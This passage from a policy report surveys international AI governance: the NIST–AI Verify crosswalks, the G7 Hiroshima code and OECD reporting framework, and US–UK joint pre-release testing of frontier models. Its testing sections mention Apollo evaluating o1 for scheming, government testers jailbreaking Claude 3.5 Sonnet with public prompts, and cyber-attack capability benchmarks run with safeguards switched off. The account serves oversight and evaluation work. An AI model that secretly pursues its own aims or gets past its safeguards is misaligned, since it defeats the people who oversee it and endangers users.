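The crosswalk leaves out AI Verify's technical tests because NIST's framework has no testing software to match them to, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* points out. The table instead matches what organisations do about testing, such as keeping records.

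Fairness testing shows how much room this leaves. NIST suggests several metrics under item 2.11, and AI Verify can calculate them. One, statistical parity difference, compares how often a lending model approves people from two groups. Another, equal opportunity difference, makes the same comparison only among people who deserved approval, meaning those who repaid their loans.

Suppose the bank tests its model on the records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who borrowed in the past, of whom 600 men and 400 women repaid. In both groups, the model approves 90 per cent of the people who repaid and nobody else, so it approves 540 men and 360 women. The statistical parity difference is 18 percentage points (54 per cent against 36), which looks like a serious problem, but the equal opportunity difference is zero.

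One office of the bank could document the first figure and another the second. Both would have followed the NIST suggestion and could fill in the matching AI Verify entries, but a reader would think they had tested different models. AI Verify has no pass mark, so it does not set out which result is acceptable either. A regulator would need the test data and the formula to compare the two results, and the crosswalk does not standardise either of them.

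The gap is even wider for frontier models, because two governments with the same documentation rule could also differ in how they elicit a model's capabilities, for example in how many attempts they give it.

### Japan's crosswalks and later work with Singapore

Japan's national AI institute and NIST matched Japan's AI Guidelines for Business to the NIST framework, completing a crosswalk of terminology in April 2024 and one of concepts that September. According to NIST, South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association added a crosswalk for its own guidebook in December. By then, a company familiar with NIST's framework could use it as a common reference point for the Singaporean, Japanese and Korean documents. But frameworks that match NIST's may not match each other, since each may overlap with a different part of it.

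This work survived the change of US government better than the council with the EU did, though crosswalks take few resources and don't need ministers to take part. In May 2025, NIST (2025) published a crosswalk between AI Verify and its guidance on generative AI. Singapore supplied this one, so it is only modest evidence of continued American effort.

### Whether shared vocabulary has to come first

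US and EU officials deliberately started with terminology. In their EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council roadmap, they argued that a common vocabulary lets people communicate about risk, which makes it possible to measure and evaluate risk in compatible ways. The "reliability" entry supports their argument, because two testers cannot tell whether their results disagree until they know that they mean the same property. Japan and NIST also worked on terms before concepts.

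The objection is that governments can agree on words instead of agreeing on anything harder. The final definition of "trustworthy AI" in the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council list partly supports this. It begins with the EU's three components (lawful, ethical and robust) and then adds NIST's list of characteristics almost word for word, so each side could sign without changing its position.

The experts wrote that they were not seeking full harmonisation and that different legal systems might need different definitions. A list of terms can still be useful, but it is poor evidence that two governments would judge the same AI system in the same way.

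Each argument is right about a different kind of term. For technical terms such as "data poisoning" (corrupting a model by tampering with its training data), the exact definition affects little besides clarity, and experts can settle it early. For "risk" or "harm", the definition helps determine which companies have legal duties and which results count as failures. Governments cannot agree on those terms first and leave policy until later, because choosing a definition is itself a policy decision. The experts could define 65 terms within six months of the roadmap because they had set aside most of the contentious ones.

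## 2023 to 2026: the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and its reports from AI developers

In May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and started the Hiroshima AI Process, a programme of talks on generative AI. The talks led to a voluntary code of conduct for developers, and then to a questionnaire in which developers publicly describe how they manage risks.

### What the G7 agreed in October 2023

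Generative AI was spreading faster than governments could pass laws on it. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls on organisations to act "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". It allows each jurisdiction to apply the code in its own way.

The leaders announced the code on 30 October 2023 together with eleven guiding principles, as The National Law Review reported. The principles are short statements. In the code, the G7 turned the same eleven points into actions and explained each one. It wants developers of the most advanced AI systems to:

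1. test for risks and reduce them throughout development, including before release
2. look for weaknesses and misuse after release
3. publish what their systems can and cannot do
4. share information and report incidents
5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk
6. protect their systems against theft and attack
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks
8. give priority to research on safety
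9. give priority to systems that help with problems such as climate change and disease
10. help to develop and adopt international technical standards
11. protect personal data and intellectual property

The G7's digital ministers endorsed the whole package on 1 December. By then it included a version of the principles for "all AI actors", including organisations that only use AI. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa considered the package a promising sign that countries were coming together on responsible AI.

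### How firm the wording is

The G7 uses "must" only once in the code, to remind states that they must respect the human rights law that already binds them. For developers, it uses "should", "are encouraged to" and sometimes "commit to". Even the words "commit to" do not commit a company that has not endorsed the code.

| Subject | Operative words | What the G7 left open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Testing "should take place in secure environments", and developers "commit to devote attention" to a list of risks | Which tests to run, who runs them, and which result should stop a release |
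| Incident reporting | "Work towards" sharing information; developers "should" share it with public authorities "as appropriate" | What counts as an incident, whom to tell and how soon |
| Security | "Invest in and implement robust security controls"; these "may include" securing model weights | How strong the protection should be |
| Disclosure | "Publicly report" capabilities and limitations; this "should include publishing transparency reports" | Which releases are significant enough, and how much detail to give |

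The G7 went much further on testing than governments had in the 2019 OECD principles. It said developers should test at several stages, especially before release, and should use independent outsiders as well as their own staff. It also named the dangers to look for, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, discrimination, and disinformation.

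The promise attached to this list is weak because developers need only "devote attention to" the risks "as appropriate". A company could keep it by considering cyberattacks and deciding that it didn't need to test for them. The G7 also wrote that organisations should not deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it did not define "substantial". Nor did it specify who the outside testers should be, and in 2026 its members disagreed over a common testing group.

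The wording on incidents is the weakest of the four. The information that developers should share could be very useful because it includes evaluation reports, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. But developers only have to "work towards" sharing it, and they can always argue that they are still doing so. The G7 also did not define "incident", a term that US and EU experts had left unresolved that spring.

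The security action is firmer and more concrete. Under it, developers should keep model weights in a secure environment with limited access, run a programme to detect insider threats, and have a process for managing vulnerabilities. Developers already have a strong commercial reason to guard their weights, so this action was probably less demanding than the others.

On disclosure, the G7 wants a transparency report for every significant new release, with details of the evaluations and the results of red-teaming. The questionnaire that the G7 later approved is less demanding, because a company describes its practices in general and can answer that it publishes test results elsewhere.

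### How the reporting framework works

The governments had promised in the code to propose ways of monitoring it. The G7's digital ministers repeated the promise in Trento, Italy, in March 2024, and the G7 then asked the OECD to develop a monitoring mechanism, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). That summer the OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes. The G7 finalised the questionnaire in December, and the OECD opened it to all eligible organisations on 7 February 2025.

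Under the first version, reporting worked like this:

1. An organisation checked whether it was eligible. It had to be based in a member country of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or in a country that had signed up to the OECD's AI principles.
2. It answered 39 questions in seven areas: evaluating risks, managing risks and information security, publishing information about its systems, internal governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and the wider benefits of AI.
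3. It attested that the answers were accurate to the best of its knowledge.
4. OECD staff checked that the organisation was eligible, that it had answered every question, and that they could open its links and other supporting material.
5. The OECD published the answers in full, and the organisation had to report again within twelve months.

These checks cover only the form of a report. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", and the OECD applied the same rule to the first version. The OECD may ask an organisation for further information in confidence, and may remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information or for acting in a way that does not match its report. But because staff do not check the answers, an outsider would usually have to discover the mismatch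 first.

The OECD says that a listing does not certify compliance with the code, which is accurate given how little its staff check. Governments have sometimes overstated what the framework does. *News & Updates*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes it as a mechanism for "checking the status of compliance" with the code.

### The first reports and one developer's answer on testing

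The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* (2025) records that they came from leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, large Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu, and much smaller organisations, including a preparatory school in South Korea. By late November there were 24 reports, nine of them from Japan and seven from the United States. None came from France, Italy or the UK, which are also G7 members.

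OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a fairly full answer to a question in the first version about how an organisation tests whether a model is fit to move "beyond the development stage". The company says it uses both people and automated methods for red-teaming. Before releasing its model GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them. They had access for several months to versions of the model from different stages of training, with safeguards at different stages of completion.

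The company also mentions work with the US and UK national AI institutes and with two independent testing organisations, METR and Apollo. METR tested how well a later model, o1, could work independently and do AI research, and Apollo tested it for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. OpenAI also states in the report that it must have sufficient safeguards before releasing a model whose capability in a dangerous area it rates "High", and before further developing one whose capability it rates "Critical".

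These facts help readers judge how seriously a company takes testing, because the length of access and the state of the safeguards affect what outsiders can find.

OpenAI does not say in its answer what the testers found. It gives no scores and does not say how many tasks or attempts the tests involved, or whether the government institutes could test the models with the safeguards off. Asked about metrics, the company names some, such as how often its systems flag an output, but gives no values. Asked how tests lead to action, it writes that the findings often lead to changes such as retraining, but it gives no example.

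OpenAI links to its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with its models, which contain some of the missing results. The report describes the company's general practice, using two models as examples, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI will treat its next model the same way.

Comparing OpenAI with a competitor is harder still. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question on testing with one sentence that directs readers to the Transparency Hub, a section of the company's website. It answers most of the other questions on testing in the same way. The hub links to the system card for Anthropic's latest model at the time, so the company did not necessarily disclose less overall. But a company can change its website without changing its report, so readers a year later may find something different at the link.

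Both companies answered "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. Answers like these are the easiest to compare but contain almost no information.

### What studies of the reports found

The OECD published its own analysis in September 2025. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) reviews the reports of 20 organisations and describes its results as preliminary. When announcing the analysis, the OECD (2025) concluded that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The reports show only that developers say they are taking such steps, because the analysts relied on the companies' descriptions and did not test any system.

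The same analysis showed that the answers varied widely. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributed this partly to the unstructured form and noted that organisations often mentioned EU legislation as an influence on their approach. If EU legislation did influence them, some of the work companies describe in their voluntary reports may be preparation for binding law, and they might have done it without the G7.

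The Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two research organisations in Washington, produced a larger independent study. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read all 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework.

They found that the organisations had described different things. Thirteen wrote about practices across the whole company, ten combined this with details of particular models, and one focused on a model. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as users of it, while the rest mixed the two or did something else. The reports ranged from 9 pages for a small German consultancy to 60 for Microsoft, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues. OpenAI's was 30 pages and Anthropic's was 10.

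Their most important findings for testing were that companies described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures such as error rates, and that most did not separate current practices from plans. A sentence such as "we test our models with outside experts" could therefore describe a regular practice or a trial with one model.

Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than their resources allowed and relied on their own published documents. The form contributed to this because many of its questions were about whether an organisation did something, and a company could answer them properly without explaining how.

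The survey is weaker evidence than the reading of the reports. The researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the respondents probably knew more about AI policy than most people in the industry. Only about half were familiar with the framework, and they did not know it in detail. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. Any bias from these connections would probably have softened the criticism of large companies.

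Researchers at the University of Tokyo asked companies why they took part. They interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations, most of them Japanese and four from the United States, and held a public meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. According to the OECD's article on the interviews, *The HAIP reporting framework*, companies had five audiences in mind, including international bodies and policymakers. This range of audiences helps explain the uneven answers, since a report meant to reassure a business customer will differ from one meant to influence a regulator. The researchers also suggested ranking or scoring the reports, but participants objected.

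### What version 2.0 changed and who is missing

After a trial with organisations from seven countries, the OECD launched a second version in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. The OECD wanted to simplify reporting, particularly for small and medium-sized companies, and to cover newer technology such as AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision (OECD, 2026).

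The new form deals with two of the problems the earlier studies identified. An organisation first states whether it builds models, builds applications on top of them or uses AI systems, so that it can concentrate on the questions that fit its role. It then answers many of the questions by choosing from a list instead of writing a long answer. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* also has a field for naming tools and metrics from an OECD catalogue.

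Fixed answers make it possible to count how many developers claim to follow a practice, but developers who select the same answer may do different things. For example, of two developers who give the same answer about outside testing, one may have given testers two days with the model and the other three months. Similarly, when a company only names a metric, readers learn what it measured but not the result.

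On 2 October 2026, the OECD published reports from 31 organisations, sixteen of which had also reported in 2025. Nine of the reports came from French organisations, up from none the year before, which suggests that holding the G7 presidency helps a government recruit participants. Many of the new participants, such as the Paris transport operator RATP, use AI or build products with it. Including them fits the aim of reaching more kinds of organisation, but their reports add little information about frontier models.

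Among the large developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian company Cohere submitted reports. Google probably did too, since one American entry is unnamed, as is the entry for Google's 2025 report. Four more organisations had joined by the end of November, none of them a major developer.

The gaps on the OECD list are considerable:

- Meta and xAI, two of the main American developers, have not reported under either version.
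- Amazon reported in October 2025 and pledged to use the new form, but it had not done so by the end of November 2026.
- Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, made the same pledge and has never reported.
- No Chinese developer has reported. The rules of 2025 appear to exclude them, because China is not in the OECD and was not among the countries that had signed its AI principles by the end of 2023.

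In May the OECD named 55 organisations that had promised to complete the new form. Six months later, only about 20 of them had a new report on the list. Others may still report, as the OECD accepts submissions at any time, but it had asked for reports by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis.

### The Friends Group and its 2026 Action Plan

Japan has also tried to win support for the process outside the G7. In May 2024 its prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group with 49 countries and regions, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. By October 2025 the group had 57 countries and one region, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By August 2026 it had 69 countries and the EU. Companies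 and international organisations can join a separate group of partners.

A government can join by supporting the spirit of the process, without having to apply the code at home or persuade any company to report. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 member countries, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose organisations the reporting rules appeared to exclude. Three of the 13 are in the EU, so their organisations may qualify through EU membership.

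The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group held its second meeting in person in Tokyo in March 2026 and agreed on a plan for the year. The plan divides the group's work between AI governance and the wider use of AI, and describes all of it as voluntary (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Japan, Thailand and the OECD offered to lead workshops on the reporting framework and the OECD principles. Japan, Singapore and the South Korean preparatory school that had filed one of the first reports planned to study how the Hiroshima documents fit with other frameworks.

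A few projects deal directly with risk. Singapore proposed a workshop on making the performance and safety of chatbots more transparent, and SaferAI, a European non-profit, planned one on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI. No government committed to testing models, requiring reports from developers or exchanging test results.

Other entries list work the partners were doing anyway. The software company Autodesk mentions more than 40 "AI transparency cards" it had already published, and Anthropic mentions its Transparency Hub and existing safety policy. The United Nations Development Programme included a plan to raise $10 billion for jobs and economic growth. An organisation can complete many of these projects without changing what it does, so a high completion rate at the end of the year would be weak evidence that the plan had made AI safer.

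### Whether unverified reports are worth having

The main criticism of the reporting framework is that companies report on their own practices and nobody checks the reports. A company with poor safety practices could submit a polished report and be listed alongside a company with good ones. It could also choose not to report, and readers would learn nothing about it. Companies that are proud of their testing have the most reason to volunteer, so the published reports probably give too favourable a picture of the industry.

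Supporters reply that voluntary reports in a common format can build up into evidence that others can compare and reuse. The OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* likens them to the standard disclosures that large banks make about their risks. The comparison is generous, because the law requires banks to make those disclosures and supervisors can inspect their records, while AI companies choose whether to report and, under the first version, also chose what to describe.

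A better argument is that writing a report can improve the company that writes it. Participants mention several internal benefits in the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Bogen and colleagues also suggest that the process can help a company clarify who is responsible for what and find gaps in its policies. This is plausible, especially for a small company that has never written its practices down. But the evidence comes largely from organisations that chose to take part, and nobody has compared their practices before and after reporting.

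Verifying a claim about testing would require expert staff and access to confidential records. Stricter checks could also drive companies away, because the scheme is voluntary. Participants already objected to the idea of scores. Even without checks, fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped to design the framework submitted a report in the first round.

Some improvements to the reports would not require the OECD to judge companies. Bogen and colleagues propose that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed, who the auditor was, when the review took place and what it found. The OECD could also ask developers of frontier models for a few facts about each major evaluation, such as the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. A company could still refuse to answer or answer falsely, but readers would see the refusal, and an outside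 tester who had worked on the same model could recognise a false answer.

For now, a government that wants to judge a frontier model can use the reports to find out which outside testers the developer says it worked with and where the developer publishes its results. The government would still have to get the results from the testers or the developer, or run its own tests.

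## 2023 to 2024: pairs of governments agree to test AI models together

In late 2023, while the G7 was asking developers to test their own models, a few governments were preparing to test those models too. The United Kingdom and the United States announced national AI institutes that November, and a year later the two institutes published their first joint test of a model. They could do this because companies voluntarily gave them access to models. In September 2026, the US government asked two of those companies to stop giving the British access.

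### What governments promised at Bletchley and Seoul

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, leaders from ten countries and the EU discussed testing with the heads of AI companies. All the G7 countries took part, along with Australia, Singapore and South Korea. China is not on the list of participants. The resulting document, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is a chair's statement, so only the British hosts are responsible for its wording.

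According to the statement, governments have a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", both before and after release. Nearly all the companies at the session were American, so this left most of the work to the United States. If they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", governments would also "plan" to share results with other countries where the developer will offer the model, which for a popular chatbot could be most of the world. The UK government's press release shortened the condition to "where relevant".

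The same ten countries and the EU met again in Seoul on 21 May 2024. They linked their plans to the Bletchley session in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They intended to share resources and data and to improve research methods, according to a summary by Digital Policy Alert. The meeting led to the International Network of national AI institutes.

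Governments did not name a model they would test or set a date for sharing results at either summit. The Bletchley text is the more useful of the two summit texts for a country without an institute, because it at least identifies who should receive results.

### The US–UK memorandum of April 2024

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and UK Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024. Donelan presented it to Parliament as a way to follow through on the Bletchley commitments (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024).

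What the public has is a short note, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), which "summarises key elements" of the memorandum. According to the note, the two institutes intend to:

- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes
- carry out at least one joint test on a model that is open to the public
- work together on technical research
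- explore exchanges of staff
- share information about all their activities, as far as laws and contracts allow

The mention of contracts matters because a company that gives one institute access to an unreleased model could use its contract to stop that institute from sharing the results with the other institute.

Official descriptions of the memorandum differ slightly. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* lists much the same plans but states more firmly that the countries will share vital information about what AI models can do and the risks they pose. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of the British institute's posts, adds that the partners will share access to models, which the government's note does not mention. With access, an institute can run its own tests on a model, which is much better than only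 receiving a partner's scores.

Neither government appears to have published the memorandum itself, so outsiders do not know how long it lasts, how either side can leave, how the institutes protect company secrets, or what they do if they disagree about how dangerous a model is.

A memorandum between governments does not oblige any company to hand over a model, so the institutes needed separate agreements with developers. The British institute tested the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. In August, the US institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI under which it would get access to their major new models before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety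 Research*, the US institute planned to work closely with the British one when suggesting safety improvements to the two companies.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two institutes first tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. They then tested OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. In both cases, they gave their findings to the developer before the release and published a summary afterwards.

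The two institutes tested Sonnet in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. They tested o1 in the first three. According to the technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first tried a small set of tasks and read through the results for anything that had unfairly held the model back. They then adjusted the prompts and the software around the model, ran the full set of tasks, reviewed the results and corrected a few faulty tasks.

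The institutes tested the same areas but set different tasks. For cyberattacks, the US institute used 40 public challenges, while the British one used 47, including 32 it had developed privately. Only the US institute published results in biology. Specialists at other US agencies, including the National Security Agency, helped it with the o1 tests.

The institutes compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its earlier version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet. The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

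| Tasks, and who set them | Upgraded Sonnet (November) | Best comparison model | o1 (December) | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber challenges at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

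Some of these differences are tiny. On the US cyber challenges, the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 and the best comparison model solved 14. The clearest advance came from o1, which solved 18, including three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. But on the British cyber challenges o1 did worse than the best comparison model, so the two institutes got opposite results when they tested the same model for the same kind of danger.

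The table is also puzzling because the four comparison models in December were the same four that the institutes had tested in November, yet the best scores changed. The best score rose from 36 to 46 per cent on the British "apprentice" challenges and from 47 to 58 per cent on general reasoning, but fell from 57 to 49 per cent on the US task of improving machine-learning models.

If the institutes had left the strongest model out of some December tests, that could explain a lower best score but not a higher one. Chance may have contributed, since the sets of tasks were small. The institutes had also adjusted the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, because o1 had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. These changes may have helped o1-preview as well. Whatever the reason, a government that compared Sonnet's November score with o1's December score could have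 drawn the wrong conclusion, even though the same institute had run both tests.

In the biology tests, Sonnet scored well below human experts on most of the multiple-choice questions about laboratory research. But it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had access to specialist software.

Both institutes got past Sonnet's safeguards, in most cases with jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse) that were already public. This is the one area where their findings clearly support each other, but they warned that views of what counts as a harmful request differ between the United States and the United Kingdom.

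The institutes acknowledged several limits to this work. They had access for only a short time, gave every model the same number of attempts, and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. Their software was also better suited to Sonnet than to the models they compared it with. They warned against treating the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". These warnings are reasonable, but they mean that an official in another country could not have used the reports to decide whether to allow either model.

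### What the two institutes have tested since 2024

In 2025 both institutes changed their names, and their work with developers focused more on finding weaknesses in safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes this work as a partnership with the British institute and refers readers to the two companies' accounts of it.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two institutes worked on separate problems. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025, through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Both institutes also worked with Anthropic to test the filters on Claude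 Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

Testers had much deeper access than in the 2024 tests. OpenAI gave the British team unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without some of their usual restrictions, and the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions similar access, including to models with no protection, as well as daily contact at critical times.

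Both companies credit the institutes with real improvements, and the speed of the fixes makes this believable. But the companies chose which findings to describe, and they had an interest in showing that the problems were under control. The institutes wrote the 2024 reports themselves and included scores that made some models look weak, which made those reports more useful to outsiders.

The institutes published scores again in July 2026, when they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This is the only test with CAISI that the British institute posted about from January to late October 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents one set of results for both institutes.

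They used two main tests. In the first, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

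The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best two models had completed it in six and seven. Because Kimi K3 made only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

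The institutes called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and the simulated network had no defenders. The institutes also had to switch off the US models' safeguards for a fair comparison, because Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their report on 23 July, so other governments had a few days' warning before anyone could download the model. The test fits the 2024 promise of a joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, although the two institutes had arguably kept that promise already by testing Meta's Llama 3.1 with Singapore in late 2024.

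### How the British institute gets access now

The British institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers, nearly all of them American, so it also needs the US government not to object.

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report described in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said that the government wanted to secure American systems first and had followed this policy with every new frontier model.

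Anthropic did not provide its model Claude Mythos 5.1. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The US policy may not have prevented that test, because an American test could have come first.

The official's reason is serious. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous to every country that uses the software, and each extra group of testers adds a risk of theft or accident. But as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out, if the British institute has to wait until after release to test the model, the developer cannot use its findings to change the safeguards before launch.

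On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1.

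When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He attributed the change to recent talks with the US government and developers. Neither he nor the US official is reported to have mentioned the 2024 memorandum, which suggests that the memorandum gave the institute little protection.

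By December the institute was again publishing results on OpenAI's newest models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed the institute's hardest simulated cyberattack, which had taken five months to build. The institute tested the models without the usual safeguards, so it again had deeper access than an ordinary user.

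### Other pairs of governments

The British institute has made similar arrangements with several other countries, and the US institute planned one with the EU's AI Office, according to the Atlantic Council, a US research organisation. The dates below for the British arrangements are when the institute posted about them.

| Pair | Date | Subject | Known output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK–France | February 2024 | Safety research with Inria, a French public research institute | No joint model test by the pair in the UK institute's posts |
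| US–EU | April 2024 | Developing tools to evaluate AI models | No known joint test |
| UK–Canada | By May 2024 | Partnership between the two national AI institutes | No joint model test by the pair in the UK institute's posts |
| UK–Australia | May 2026 | Good practice in evaluation, and sharing research findings | An agreement between the institutes; no joint test by the pair in the UK institute's posts |
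| UK–Germany | June 2026 | Safe development of advanced AI and better understanding of its risks | A joint statement; no joint test by the pair in the UK institute's posts |

The institute may have exchanged staff, methods or confidential results with these partners without writing about it. The agreements with Australia and Germany are too recent to have produced much. France and Canada have had more than two years, but both belong to the International Network, so they may prefer to test models there.

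### Whether pairs move faster, and who is left out

The argument for working in pairs is that two governments can agree without waiting for the most reluctant member of a large group. The US–UK record supports this at first sight. The institutes published their first joint test less than eight months after the memorandum, while the G7's first reports from developers came almost 18 months after its code of conduct and contain very few test results.

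The exercise with Singapore is a better comparison than the G7, which never planned to run tests. In that exercise, three institutes tested Llama 3.1 between October and November 2024. Adding a third country did not make it noticeably slower than the Sonnet test, but it used much easier material. NIST acknowledged that some of the question sets were probably too easy for current models, and that the aim was to learn how to work together.

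The US–UK pair had better access because Anthropic and OpenAI were willing to show unreleased models to two governments with strong technical staff. The companies might well have refused ten governments. The other pairs in the table have not published anything comparable, so having few partners is not enough on its own. The US–UK pair worked because one country had most of the developers and the other had built an unusually large institute. By November 2026 the US centre, now called CAISSI, received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*.

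Critics can object that arrangements like this leave most countries without results. The institutes published their 2024 reports for anyone to read, which the memorandum did not require, as far as its published summary shows. But the Sonnet report came out four weeks after the model's release and the o1 report 13 days after, too late for a government in Nairobi or Jakarta to use either to prepare for the launch. Such a government also could not see the British findings on biology, probably the area where it would find it hardest to run its own tests.

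The institutes have good reasons to withhold some of this. Detailed biological results could help someone build a weapon, and developers would probably offer less access if they expected every finding to reach dozens of governments. These reasons are weaker for basic facts about how the institutes ran a test, and for a warning, before a model's release, that it is unusually good at cyberattacks.

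Outsiders have since come to rely more on the British institute. N+ also reports that the US centre stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August 2026. The British institute still publishes its findings, but it can test the leading American models before release only while the US government and the developers allow it.

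## 2024 to 2026: what happened when several countries tested the same models

In the US–UK tests of 2024, each institute set its own tasks, so when their results conflicted, readers could not tell whether the cause was the model or the test. Between November 2024 and July 2025, members of the International Network of national AI institutes ran three exercises in which they gave the same models shared sets of tasks and looked for the causes of any differences in the results. Because the members were studying their own methods, the exercises provide little evidence about how dangerous any model was, but much better evidence of how easily competent laboratories can get different scores.

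### The Network's members and its change of name

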